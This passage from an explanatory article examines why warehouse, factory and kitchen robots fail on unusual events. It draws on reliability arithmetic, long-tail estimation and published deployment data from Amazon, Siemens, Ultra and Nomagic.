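# Why robots struggle with unusual events in kitchens, warehouses and other unstructured workplaces

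## What counts as an unusual event in physical work?

Robotic manipulation is the use of robots to grasp, move and place objects. In this work, an *unusual event* is a situation that the robot's designers or training data did not cover, or barely covered. Factories have used robot arms for decades, mostly for motions that never vary. Companies now also use them in warehouses, laundries and kitchens, where the objects and surroundings change from hour to hour. The robots there do some routine work reliably, but they still stop, make errors or need help when they meet an unusual event.

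For example, a robot arm with a suction cup might lift a shiny bag of coffee out of a bin with a small carton stuck to the bag's underside. A person would feel the extra weight, shake the carton loose or peel it off with the other hand, and carry on.

The robot's first difficulty is sensing the problem. Many picking robots measure the shape of a scene with a depth camera, which sends out light and calculates distances from the reflections. *Vision-Based Hand Shadowing for Robotic Manipulation via Inverse Kinematics* (2026) lists foil and plastic wrap among the surfaces that make those readings unreliable. The vacuum sensor gives a normal reading because the cup has sealed properly on the bag. A force sensor in the wrist may register the added weight, but that helps only if the software has an expected weight for the bag alone. The software must then infer whether the odd shape under the bag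 is a second item or a fold in the plastic, and which of the two items the customer ordered. Finally, the arm must free the carton without dropping the coffee, which it can't do unless someone has programmed or taught it a suitable movement.

Amazon engineers call it a multi-pick failure when a robot inadvertently picks and places more than one item at a time (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023, *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success*). Amazon's Vulcan Pick robot is especially prone to this because it pulls products sideways out of fabric shelves, and friction can drag a neighbouring item along. To prevent it, a camera on the arm records ten images a second and software tracks every item in the bin. When the wrong item is about to cross the front edge, the arm pauses and puts the items back (Park, Kulick and colleagues, *Vulcan Pick*). Multi-picks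 still made up 121 of the robot's 467 failures in a live warehouse between January and March 2025, or about one in every 43 attempts.

Engineers can expect a type of event that happens once in 43 attempts without being able to anticipate each instance. Amazon's engineers expected multi-picks and programmed a response, but they could not prepare for every bag, every carton and every way that items stick together. Objects that are ordinary to a warehouse worker can also be unusual for a robot. Black parcels absorb the depth camera's light, and in the warehouse setup in *Any to Full* (2026), the robot grasped them successfully only 39% of the time using raw depth readings. After software filled in the missing depth, it succeeded 100% of the time. Clear plastic causes a similar problem in kitchens. In *Masked Depth Modeling for Spatial Perception* (2026), a robot hand could not grasp a transparent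 storage box at all using raw depth readings, but succeeded in 10 of 20 tries with corrected ones. What counts as unusual therefore depends at least as much on the robot's preparation as on how rare the event is.

### Structured and unstructured workplaces

A welding arm in a car plant has almost nothing to adapt to. It welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times, an example from *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey of robot abilities for the research group Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026). The arm works in a *structured environment*, which *Grasping and Manipulation with a Multi-Fingered Hand* (2020) describes as one where engineers know the exact shape and position of every object in advance and no outside force rearranges them. The arm can work there without a camera, but it can't respond well to surprises. Aaron Parness, who leads the Vulcan project, said in a 2025 Amazon article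 that when older industrial robots make unexpected contact, they either make an emergency stop or smash through, often without registering that they have hit anything.

An *unstructured environment* is a workplace whose objects, layout and people change in ways that nobody arranged for the robot. A home kitchen is a clear example. *Towards Conscious Service Robots* (2025) describes how several kinds of variation compound: single objects differ, their possible arrangements are endless, rooms differ in layout and surfaces, and the robot's own body changes with wear. A warehouse picking station looks tidier but has much of the same variety. Park and colleagues report that a single building stocks millions of unique products, that the stock changes continuously, and that a typical bin holds between two and eight items. According to Amazon Science's *How Amazon's Vulcan robots use touch to plan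 and execute motions* (2025), items are deliberately placed at random to make it less likely that two work stations need the same set of shelves at once.

Many workplaces fall somewhere in between. *MROS* (2020), a paper on control software that adapts while the robot is running, calls warehouses and factory floors "semi-structured" because the floor plan can change from day to day and people share some of the space. Engineers can also make a workplace more structured. Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) did this at a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany, where a pair of robot arms packed transparent bags of accessories into boxes (*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*). They put up light panels and built fixtures to hold the box and the bin in place, so that little except the bags could vary. Even so, in 23% of the failed attempts in the final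 unconstrained trials, the robot grasped several bags at once because its software failed to detect where one transparent bag ended and the next began.

### Three ways to control a robot arm

The welding arm uses *scripted motion*, in which an engineer stores a sequence of positions and the controller replays it. The controller continues the sequence even if a second item is hanging from the gripper.

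*Perception with planned grasps* means the robot computes a new movement for each scene. Vulcan Pick's software outlines every item in the camera image, builds a three-dimensional model of the bin, and finds the ordered product by comparing the outlines with reference photographs. It then searches for flat patches where the suction cup could seal, generates about 1,000 candidate grasps per item, discards those that would hit something or touch a neighbouring item, and ranks the rest by hand-written criteria. Older planners calculated contact forces from an exact model of each object. Wang, van Baar and colleagues (2025) note in *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* that this limits those planners where the range of items is open-ended.

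Amazon's Robin robots lift packages off conveyor belts. The hand-written rule "take the highest package first" fails when one part of a package sticks out of the pile and the rest is buried. Li and colleagues write that adding rules for every such case "quickly becomes intractable". They instead trained a model on about 395,000 past picks to predict which grasps would hold. In a trial with more than a million picks per method, the model raised the success rate from 92.3% to 93.7%.

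A *learned policy* is a program, usually a neural network, trained to turn what the robot senses into its next movement. In *imitation learning*, the policy learns to reproduce the actions in *demonstrations*, which are recordings of people performing the task, often by steering the robot. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a policy built on a model trained broadly on images and text. It takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Engineers adapt it by *fine-tuning*, which is further training on data from one task, robot or site.

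The Siemens team fine-tuned π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, on 2,535 demonstrations, or about ten hours of steering the robot. Of these, 242 showed *recovery*, the return to the task after an error such as picking up several bags. The policy did not include two tricks that human packers use, shaking the bag to settle its contents and curling it to fit the gap in the box. The operators could not steer either motion consistently, and shaking was also difficult because the policy keeps no memory of what it did a moment ago. Instead, the robot lifted the bag and let gravity settle the contents. Zhu and colleagues report that the final success rates did not meet expectations.

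Learned policies also change how engineers deal with failures. Park and colleagues tried them for Vulcan Pick's arm motions, and their success rates were comparable to the hand-written version's. But engineers can often find and repair a bad rule, whereas they have to train a failing policy further without making it worse at what it already does well.

### What the training data cover

The *training distribution* is the range of situations in the training data and how often each occurs. For their first 693 demonstrations, the Siemens team kept the bin sparse, settled the contents of each bag to one side, and laid the bags where the robot could grasp them directly. A dense pile of scrambled bags is *out-of-distribution* for a policy trained only on those demonstrations. The team later recorded 1,401 demonstrations of such piles to add them to the training distribution.

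*Distribution shift* is any difference between the situations at work and the training distribution, even if nothing in those situations is new. In Robotics 24/7's *Picking Robots Gain Speed and Accuracy*, an interviewee who works on parcel-picking robots describes days of mostly polybags (soft plastic mailers) and days of mostly boxes. Training data from the box days would include polybags, but far fewer than a robot handles on a polybag day. Shift can also build up over months. Li and colleagues compared a model trained on older data with one trained on newer data. For grasps near the centre of a package, the newer model ranked a successful pick above a failed one 75.5% of the time, against 72.5% for the older. However, the newer data set was also larger, and the two models performed about equally on grasps spread across the whole package, so the result is limited evidence of drift.

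An *edge case* is one rare situation that the system handles badly. Park and colleagues give the example of black earbuds and white earbuds in nearly identical packaging in the same bin. The *long tail* is the many kinds of event that are each rare but together common. It slows progress. Repairing the most frequent failure helps a great deal, but the remaining causes are increasingly specialised, so each later repair prevents fewer failures.

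### Six kinds of unusual event

It helps to sort unusual events by what has changed since the engineers designed or trained the robot.

| What has changed | In a kitchen | At a warehouse picking station |
|---|---|---|
| New object | A zucchini, where every demonstration used a carrot | A product that joined the catalogue this morning |
| Familiar object in a new state | A dishwasher that is nearly full; food that has dried onto a plate | A carton whose lid has come open |
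| Layout or lighting | Low evening sun across the worktop | A replacement lamp that is brighter than the old one |
| Fault in the robot | Grease on the gripper's fingertips | A torn suction cup |
| Action by a person | A cook takes the bowl that the robot is reaching for | A worker rearranges a bin after the camera has recorded it |
| Instruction | "Put the carrot in the sink" in place of "on the plate" | An order for two of an item, where the robot has only ever picked one |

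The zucchini and sink examples come from *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025), which sorts changes by what they affect: the camera image, the instruction, or the movement the task requires. Evening sun may alter only the image, while swapping a carrot for a zucchini alters all three. A change that alters only the required movement poses a different problem because it doesn't show in the image. For example, a jar may be heavier than it looks. Li and colleagues note that Robin's cameras can hardly reveal some properties of a package, including its mass and how that mass is distributed inside.

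Gao and colleagues define visual changes by the images at the start of a task, so their scheme is less suited to events that begin partway through, like the carton that sticks to the coffee bag or a hand that reaches into the bin. It also barely accounts for equipment wear, which matters in workplaces. Li and colleagues traced a sizeable share of failed picks to factors their model had no data on, such as degraded suction cups.

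Designers can eliminate some kinds of unusual event. Rivière and Denain note that Vulcan operates in a zone without people. Its instructions are also narrow, since the warehouse software specifies a product and a bin. A household robot would have to cope with people and open-ended requests.

### Where autonomous robots work today

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain rated 14 tasks on a five-level scale. They excluded robots that follow scripts or that people control.

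| Level | Meaning | Handling objects | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven economic value | Picking and placing varied items | Underwater inspection |
| Pilot deployment | Real use in a limited area or scope | None | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Validated in lab | Most of the required abilities work under controlled conditions | Sorting packages on a conveyor; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom | None |
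| Significant limits in lab | Single skills work, under severe constraints | Connecting cables in a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash | None |
| Early research stage | Only fragments of the task work | Assembling furniture; cooking simple meals | None |

All three navigation tasks were in real use. Of the eleven handling tasks, only simple picking was in real use, in warehouses that operators can design around the robot.

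A task's placement depends a good deal on how the task is worded. Amazon's Robin arms were already moving up to five million packages a day from conveyors by 2023, but package sorting is rated only "validated in lab" because the listed task also requires rotating packages and spreading them flat. The evidence for the top level is also weaker than the label suggests. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such warehouse robots are over 99% reliable, while Park and colleagues measured a 91% success rate for Vulcan Pick's extraction attempts in early 2025. Different robots, dates or definitions of failure may explain the difference.

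Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle to wider use is transfer, the ability to cope with new objects, places and tasks without extensive retraining. Few demonstrations test it. Physical Intelligence has shown robots folding laundry and tidying bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data, which covers new objects and changed layouts. Nobody had yet tested how robots clean a kitchen when the dishwasher is nearly full or the amount of food left on the plates varies.

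## How rarely must a robot fail before it can work alone?

Whether a robot can work alone depends on how many attempts it makes as well as how often it succeeds. A picking cell, which is a robot arm with its own bins and conveyor, might make 600 picks an hour. At a 99% success rate it fails six times an hour, and a worker who has to fix each failure can hardly leave. At the same success rate, a robot cook that makes 30 dishes an hour fails about once every three hours.

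| Success rate | Picking cell: one failure every | Robot cook: one failure every |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 99.9% | 100 minutes | 33 hours |
| 99.99% | 17 hours | 333 hours |

ABB's product page for its *robotic item picker*, a warehouse arm with suction grippers, lists a picking accuracy above 99.5% and a peak speed of 1,400 picks an hour. At that speed, if every inaccurate pick needed a person, the robot could still require help up to seven times an hour.

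The table underestimates how often a robot cook would fail, because a dish takes many steps and one bad step can spoil it. If a recipe has ten steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the whole dish succeeds 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of the time, which means nearly three failed dishes an hour. To get 99.9% of dishes right, the robot would have to complete each step 99.99% of the time. Longer tasks are more likely to fail. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) gives the example of 50 steps at 98% each, which leaves about a 36% chance of finishing. These calculations assume that steps fail independently and that the robot never corrects a mistake. A robot that can recover, for example by noticing a dropped spoon and picking it up, will do better.

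### What each failure costs

A failure matters least when the robot can try again. In *Practice Is Not Free* (2026), a robot practised placing a cube on a tray. Most failures ended quickly, with the gripper dropping the cube beside the tray, but a few lasted until the time limit. Attempts made right after a failure succeeded 62% of the time, the same rate as attempts overall. If that held for every retry, the robot would succeed within three tries about 95% of the time. Retries help much less when the cause of the failure persists. The robot hand that could not grasp a transparent storage box using raw depth readings would probably have kept missing it.

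When a robot stops and needs a person's help, both lose working time. A damaged item has to be replaced, and the customer's order may go out late. A breakdown can block a whole line. Christina Gomez-Terry, a vice president at the warehouse robot company Plus One Robotics, told Robotics & Automation News that a hose ends up tearing after half a million cycles, and not always in the same place. At one cycle per pick, that is about five weeks of continuous work for the picking cell. The tear barely changes the success rate, but the cell stands idle until someone fits a new hose.

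Injuries need a stricter limit than other failures. A robot that hurt someone once in a million picks could have a success rate of 99.9999%, but at 600 picks an hour, eight hours a day, it would hurt someone about every 208 working days. Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that risk matters more than frequency when lives are at stake.

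A single success rate doesn't show how much time a robot's failures take up or how often it needs a worker's help. Suppose two robots each attempt 4,800 picks in eight hours and fail on the first attempt 48 times, a success rate of 99%. The first robot drops the item 47 times, spending five seconds on each retry, and needs a worker once, for three minutes. It loses about seven minutes. The second robot needs a worker for three minutes after every failure, so it loses two hours and 24 minutes.

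The rate also depends on what people count. In *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out that 90% success with retries is not the same as 90% on the first attempt. They want researchers to record retries and human help separately. The rate also varies with the items a robot handles. The robot maker Brightpick notes in *How Reliable Is Robotic Picking in Real Warehouse Operations?* that first-attempt errors may rise when robots take on more complex products, even though the robots then do more of the warehouse's work. An operator could therefore raise the success rate by giving the hard products back to people.

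*Habilis-β* (2026), a paper on a VLA, uses two other measures: tasks completed per hour and average running time between *interventions* (occasions when a person has to help). Slow recoveries lower the first, and frequent interventions lower the second. Neither includes damage or injury, which need to be counted separately.

### Events the robot has never met

Suppose a picking robot can encounter 1,000 kinds of unusual event, each occurring once in 100,000 picks on average. Together they affect 1% of picks. If the robot fails whenever one occurs and handles everything else perfectly, its success rate is 99%.

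Suppose engineers watch the first 100,000 picks and permanently fix every kind of event they see. The chance that a given kind never appears in that time is (1 − 1/100,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so roughly 370 kinds remain unknown and still affect about 0.37% of picks. After a week of round-the-clock work and some 630 fixes, the robot still fails about twice an hour. Reaching 99.9% reliability would take about 230,000 picks. A robot cook facing the same mix of events would take longer, because it needs 139 days of non-stop work to make its first 100,000 dishes.

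In practice, engineers don't know how many kinds of event exist, but they can use their own records to estimate how often unseen kinds will occur. The method is the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of trials. Ordinary picks count as one kind that has been seen many times. In the example, about 368 kinds will have been seen exactly once in 100,000 picks, which gives 0.37% and matches the true figure. The number of kinds never seen is about the same, but only because of the round numbers in the example.

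*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) mentions a way to see why this works. If we remove one pick from the record, the rest will include another of its kind unless that kind occurred exactly once. The share of picks whose kind occurred only once therefore approximates the chance that the next pick will be of a new kind.

The example is an easy case because all its events are equally rare. In a *heavier tail*, more of the total probability comes from kinds of event that are each extremely rare. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2014) analyses tails that roughly follow a power law. For these, the unseen share shrinks approximately as n^(α−1), where n is the number of picks and α is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger for heavier tails. Halving the unseen share takes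 four times as many picks when α = 0.5 and 32 times as many when α = 0.8. Progress slows because the more common unknown events turn up first, and the rarer ones take longer to appear.

*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) gives an extreme example of two self-driving cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average. The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, so a billion miles of testing reveals each kind about ten times. The second faces 100,000 kinds, so the same amount of testing reveals only about 1% of them. Fixing that 1% increases the average distance between surprises to just 1.01 million miles.

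The Good-Turing estimate depends on what counts as one kind of event. A torn bag of coffee and a torn bag of rice might be one kind or two. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, tested this with data from wearable motion sensors. They divided 14 activities into 78 kinds of situation, using the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, and the share with too few examples rose.

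They also extend the idea to thinly covered situations, meaning those seen fewer than a chosen number of times, since one example may not be enough to learn from. Overall accuracy is then a weighted average of accuracy on well-covered and thinly covered situations. If 2% of picks involve thinly covered situations and the robot succeeds at half of them, its overall success rate is only 98.9% even if it succeeds at 99.9% of the rest.

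### How many trials show that failures are rare?

Even if a robot fails less than once in 1,000 picks, a buyer needs about 3,000 picks without a failure to establish that with 95% confidence. If the true failure rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 successes in a row would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. More generally, the *rule of three* puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials without a failure. If the robot fails once, the buyer needs about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim.

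The picking cell can make 3,000 attempts in five hours, while the robot cook needs 100 hours. To show that it fails less than once in 10,000 dishes, the cook would need to work for 1,000 hours without a failure.

Small laboratory trials can't support claims like these. Gao, Gautam and colleagues calculate that 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a failure rate as high as 13.9%, and 50 in 50 with a rate as high as 5.8%. They also estimate that it takes about 356 trials of each policy to reliably distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one. The standard test in *Habilis-β* is one hour of continuous running. By the rule of three, an hour without an intervention is compatible with an average of up to three interventions an hour.

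The rule assumes that trials are independent, but trials from five hours in one warehouse may not be. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a set of simulated factory tasks, runs jobs one after another without resetting the scene, so each job starts in whatever state the last one left. Counting those jobs as independent trials would make the results look more certain than they are. For claims about unfamiliar objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) recommends counting objects rather than attempts, so 3,000 picks of 30 products would count as a sample of 30.

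The trials must also resemble the work the robot will do. Oliver Ortlieb, technology chief of the start-up Ultra Robotics, described a box-sorting robot that worked perfectly through a couple of weeks of tests, Manufacturing Dive reported. At the customer's site, its suction gripper tore the shipping label off the first package. Labels take time to stick firmly, and those on the test boxes had been there for weeks, so another 3,000 trials with the same boxes would not have revealed the problem.

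Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that every software update and every change in a self-driving car's surroundings could invalidate evidence from earlier experience. A warehouse robot faces both kinds of change when engineers retrain it and new products arrive.

Engineers can look for rare failures more efficiently by searching simulations for the disturbances that cause them. They can also simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur in reality, then correct for this when they calculate the failure rate. However, Gao, Gautam and colleagues caution that the results depend on how the simulator models physics and disturbances. For example, a simulator that models every label as firmly stuck would not have revealed Ortlieb's problem either.

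### Where practitioners put the threshold

Markus Wulfmeier, chief scientist at Nomagic, which makes warehouse picking and packing robots, told Fortune in July 2026 that simulation and human demonstrations can bring a model to 80% success on a fairly wide range of tasks, but that 80% is basically useless in a real warehouse. At that rate, a robot making 600 picks an hour would fail 120 times an hour. In the same article, *Nomagic’s new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success*, Kahn (2026) adds that automation often stops being economical if a robot needs a person even once an hour. Nomagic's chief executive, Kacper Nowicki, said robots must be 99.9% reliable to be allowed in the building.

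These two thresholds nearly agree for a fast picking cell. If the cell makes 600 picks an hour and needs one intervention, 99.83% of its picks need no help. At one intervention an hour, a robot cook that makes 30 dishes an hour completes only 96.7% of them without help, so a percentage that suits a warehouse can't simply be applied to a kitchen.

Nomagic has a commercial interest in setting a high standard. It sells a system in which conventional software catches the VLA's errors, and Nowicki says it exceeds 99.9% from the first day. In her interview with Robotics & Automation News, Gomez-Terry recommended designing a robot from the start to run for at least an hour before it needs a person. She treats that as a minimum, but Nomagic's account puts it close to the point of failure. Plus One also has a commercial interest, since it sells robots that people supervise. Ortlieb expects autonomy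 and hardware to take a long time to reach even 99.9%, yet Ultra already installs robots for customers and focuses on recovery from failures.

None of the three articles gives the costs behind these thresholds, so the claim that one intervention an hour makes a robot uneconomic relies on the word of companies that sell robots. Labour time alone doesn't obviously support the claim, because if each stop takes a worker three minutes, one stop an hour uses 5% of that worker's time. The cost could be much higher if the worker has to interrupt other work or the robot waits a long time for help, or lower if one remote operator serves several robots.

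Working without anyone on call is much harder. If any stop ends the night's work, a picking cell that stops every 100 minutes on average has less than a 1% chance of getting through an eight-hour night, and one that stops every 17 hours has about a 62% chance. For a 95% chance, the cell could need help only about once in 94,000 picks, a success rate of roughly 99.999%. The robot cook, making 240 dishes a night, would need to complete about 99.98% of its dishes without help for the same chance.

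Machines in more structured settings can run for far longer without failing. AutoStore, whose robots move storage bins around a fixed grid, says its customers have averaged more than 3,000 hours between failures. To match that, a picking cell could fail only once in 1.8 million picks. But a cell that can set a difficult item aside and move on to the next one can miss far more picks than that and still work through the night.

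## How do warehouse robots fare with unusual items and events?

One of the most detailed public records of a working warehouse robot's failures comes from Amazon. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) analyses 100,000 attempts by robots to put products onto shelves in a large warehouse. People checked and labelled the outcome of every attempt, and 86% succeeded.

### Pushing products into crowded shelves

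Amazon keeps stock in fabric bookcases divided into bins, and mobile robots carry the bookcases around the building. Stowing means putting a newly arrived product into a bin, which people do more than 14 billion times a year. The bins are usually partly full of unrelated products, and elastic bands across the front keep the contents from falling out in transit. A stowing robot has to open the bands, find or make a gap, and insert the product without knocking anything else out.

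A person first takes products out of plastic totes and removes any that the robot shouldn't handle, such as liquids and damaged goods. Conveyors carry the rest to a wall of 32 slots beside each robot. Cameras photograph the bookcase, and software trained to see past the bands estimates how much room each bin has, or could have if its contents were moved. The software then chooses a product, a bin and one of several programmed motions. One machine hooks the bands aside, and a robot arm holds the product between two paddles lined with small conveyor belts, which feed it into the bin. The arm also carries a thin aluminium plank that can slide into the bin and sweep other products aside.

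Amazon designed the system for 80% of the warehouse's products and leaves the other 20% to people, so the results cover a wide range of products but exclude those the system wasn't designed to handle.

An attempt counts as a success only if the product ends up in the right place and nothing falls or breaks. In an *unproductive cycle*, the robot fails to insert the product but keeps hold of it and returns it to the wall for another try. Any other outcome is a *defect*.

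| Outcome | All attempts | Inserting into free space | Sweeping products aside first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 85.9% | 90.7% | 66.7% |
| Unproductive cycle | 9.3% | 5.7% | 23.7% |
| Defect | 4.8% | 3.6% | 9.7% |
| Number of attempts | about 100,000 | 79,795 | 20,204 |

In most defects, a product fell to the floor (3.77% of all attempts). The robot damaged something in 0.24% of attempts. The remaining defects (0.82% of attempts) were problems such as a product sticking out of the bin, which could cause trouble when the bookcase moved.

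Sweeps made up a fifth of the attempts but half of the unproductive cycles and 40% of the defects. When a gap already exists, the robot only has to line the product up with it, and most failures come from calibration errors or from soft products whose shape differs from the expected one. A sweep adds steps that can go wrong. The robot has to get the plank between the bin wall and the nearest product, which is difficult if the product is resting against the wall. The robot can try to push the product deeper into the bin, but a long, rigid one may not move. A soft one can fold around the plank, so the robot can't locate the wall by touch.

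Even when the plank gets in, the products may not squeeze together as far as the software predicted. In one failed sweep, the lip of the bin partly hid a blister pack, and the ridges in its clear plastic made the other products jam.

Part of the difference comes from how full the bins are. The software uses up free space first and sweeps only when it needs more, so sweeps happen in fuller bins, where a plain insertion would probably do worse too.

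The robot can improve its estimates by touch. Estimates from camera images alone were too low by 36 mm on average, partly because images don't show how far products will compress. When the software could also use force readings from the robot's previous stow in the same bin, the average error almost disappeared. Individual estimates were still nearly as scattered as before, with the standard deviation falling from 40 mm to 34 mm, so the estimate for a particular bin could still be well off.

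### Drops, damage and their cost

The elastic bands were the leading cause of drops. In 4.8% of attempts they didn't open fully, and a band that catches a product can fling it back out of the bin. The robot carried on even when its software detected the problem because, Hudson and colleagues explain, 60% of these attempts still succeeded and finishing one took only one to four seconds more. But these attempts also produced 19% of all drops, which works out to a drop in about 15% of them, compared with about 3% of other attempts. The engineers were developing a model to determine when the robot should abandon an attempt.

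Other drops happened because the robot didn't detect a problem. One soft toy in a plastic bag caught on the edge of the bin, bent downwards and slid off. The robot monitors insertion by force and gripper position, and a soft toy transmits too little force for either to give a clear warning. Hudson and colleagues think the robot will need to watch the product as it goes in.

An unproductive cycle wastes only time, taking 18 to 20 seconds on average, compared with 11 to 14 for a successful one. Drops and damage require a person's help. In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 products an hour, close to the 243 that people managed on the same floor. If the failure rates in the 100,000 attempts applied, each robot was dropping about ten products an hour and damaging one roughly every hour and a half. A worker can presumably pick up some dropped products without stopping the robot. Even so, Nomagic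 says robots often stop being economical at one intervention an hour, and these robots would need far more help than that.

Defects are a bigger obstacle than speed. Hudson and colleagues write that even a fairly low rate of damage would make the system commercially unviable, and that wider use will require a disproportionate effort to reduce defects. The causes of damage have little in common. More than a quarter of the damage came from falls. Another 14% happened to books during insertion, for example when the pages caught on a neighbouring product and folded back. About 10% came from crushing light boxes, because the gripper squeezed everything with the same force of 80 newtons, roughly the weight of an eight-kilogram object. Adjusting the grip to the product's weight would probably prevent most of the crushing, but it wouldn't help with the books, which may need a separate motion.

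Some of the failures occurred because the software accepts risky insertions if they are likely to raise the number of products stowed per hour and, up to 5% of the time, deliberately tries less promising options to collect training data. Hudson and colleagues expect a mature system to still have unproductive cycles, but at about 3% instead of 9%. In a separate test at one station, a model that predicted the chance of success for each combination of product, bin and motion raised the rate from 308 to 326 products an hour.

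### How much does choosing a better grasp help?

Amazon also tried to reduce failures in robots that lift objects with several suction cups. Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a proposed grasp would succeed, using about 275,000 labelled picks of loose products from a pile. The robot had succeeded in about 92% of these picks. In a smaller set, the robot chose among possible grasps at random, so it more often tried to lift products partly buried under others, and it succeeded only about 81% of the time.

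The comparison suggests that a picking robot's success rate depends heavily on being able to choose the easiest product first. A robot that must fetch a particular product for a customer has less choice.

The model ranked a successful grasp above a failed one 90.6% of the time on the ordinary picks and 85.9% of the time on the random picks. Further training on about 8,500 random picks raised the latter figure to 88.1%. Wang and colleagues then used the model for about 17,000 picks over one week. They estimated that it could reduce failed picks by 38% and drops by 41%, but multi-picks by only 2%, compared with Amazon's existing method.

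Drops and multi-picks usually cost more than a failed pick that the robot can retry. A dropped product may get in the way of other robots, and a multi-pick causes later errors because the automated system no longer has an accurate record of where items are. A robot could therefore fail less often and still cost more to run if its remaining failures were drops and multi-picks.

The second study involved packages instead of loose products. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to adjust a grasp before the robot tries it. The researchers made about 28,000 examples by randomly shifting and rotating 1,000 real picks in software. An existing model scored each grasp before and after the change, and a new model learned which direction improved the score. When the robot plans a pick, the new model moves the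 suction cups in small steps towards a better position. In one example it moved them off the shipping label, which suction can tear away.

The test covered two million picks, half with the adjustment and half without. It took place at stations built to resemble Amazon's Robin stations, so results in live warehouses might differ.

| Event | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pick | 2.23% | 1.80% |
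| Multi-pick | 0.84% | 0.89% |
| No feasible grasp | 4.49% | 4.48% |

Missed picks fell by 0.43 percentage points, or 19.25% in relative terms. For a cell that makes 600 picks an hour, that would mean about 11 missed picks an hour instead of 13. After most of them the package is still on the conveyor or can be picked again, but a package that lands outside the conveyor needs a person and can block the station. (The study doesn't separate the two in its totals.)

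Multi-picks became slightly more common. Li and colleagues suggest that a better grip also makes a robot more likely to lift extra items. A firmer seal on the bag of coffee, for instance, doesn't detach the carton stuck underneath. The adjustment also didn't help when the software found no grasp that the arm could reach without a collision, which happened about twice as often as a missed pick. Better predictions help a robot choose among the actions it can take, but some situations require an action it can't take, such as moving another package out of the way first.

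### Vision-language-action models at paying customers

VLAs could in principle supply some of those missing options, because a policy trained on demonstrations isn't limited to a fixed list of motions. By 2026 some companies were using them for paid warehouse work, though the published results come from the companies themselves.

Ultra's robots pack online orders at workstations built for people. In a February post published by Physical Intelligence (2026), Ultra reported that a robot running π0.6, a newer version of the model in the Siemens trial, had packed real orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. Remote staff take over when the model gets stuck. Ultra sells the robots and Physical Intelligence supplies the model, so both have an interest in a good result. The figure also comes from a single filmed shift, which may have gone better than usual.

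Ultra's robots needed someone on call, but the post doesn't define autonomy, so it's unclear how often that person had to step in. If autonomy means the share of time a robot worked without help, remote staff controlled it for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. They might have stepped in twice for long repairs or a hundred times for ten seconds each, and the hundred short interventions would keep an operator much busier. If autonomy means the share of orders packed without help, a robot that packed 150 an hour would have needed help five times an hour.

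Ultra also says π0.6 recovers from edge cases more intelligently than earlier versions, choosing from a wider range of strategies and sticking with the one it picks. This improvement would be the most relevant to unusual events, but Ultra gives no figures for it.

Nomagic used its VLA more narrowly, for the most common edge cases in which a robot gets stuck and calls for help. Its robots already picked and packed orders with conventional software. Kahn reports that the first customer was Brack.Alltron, a large Swiss online retailer, and that Nomagic says adding the VLA roughly halved the rate of interventions caused by the robot.

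Nomagic measured this itself, and the article gives no starting rate. Going from two interventions an hour to one would make a large practical difference, but going from 20 to ten would leave a robot that still needs constant attention. The figure also excludes stops that Nomagic doesn't attribute to the robot. These might include jammed conveyors or badly packed bins, which workers also have to deal with. Nomagic started with the most common edge cases, so the next halving is likely to be harder.

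Some evidence suggests that the robots need little attention. Roland Brack, the retailer's founder, said they run autonomous shifts through nights and Sundays, but he didn't say how often they stop or whether anyone is on call. Nomagic concedes that its VLA doesn't reach 99.9% success on its own.

The company has also built a system for handling two-piece shoeboxes, whose lids tend to come off when a robot lifts the box. It won an industry award for the system in 2026. Shoeboxes are common enough in fashion warehouses to justify a dedicated system, but most unusual products are too rare.

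### Thirty bags in a bin

*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* shows in more detail how a VLA fails, because it describes the errors in each failed attempt during a Siemens factory trial. The final tests used bins of 30 randomly placed bags, each holding a manual and a cable. The robot had one minute to pack each bag. The engineers then removed that bag whether or not the robot had succeeded, so that a difficult bag could not delay the rest of the test.

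In the first of three trials, the contents of every bag had been moved to one side. This left an obviously empty part for the robot to grasp and kept the contents together as it lowered the bag into the box. In the other two trials, the contents lay anywhere in the bag, as they would in production.

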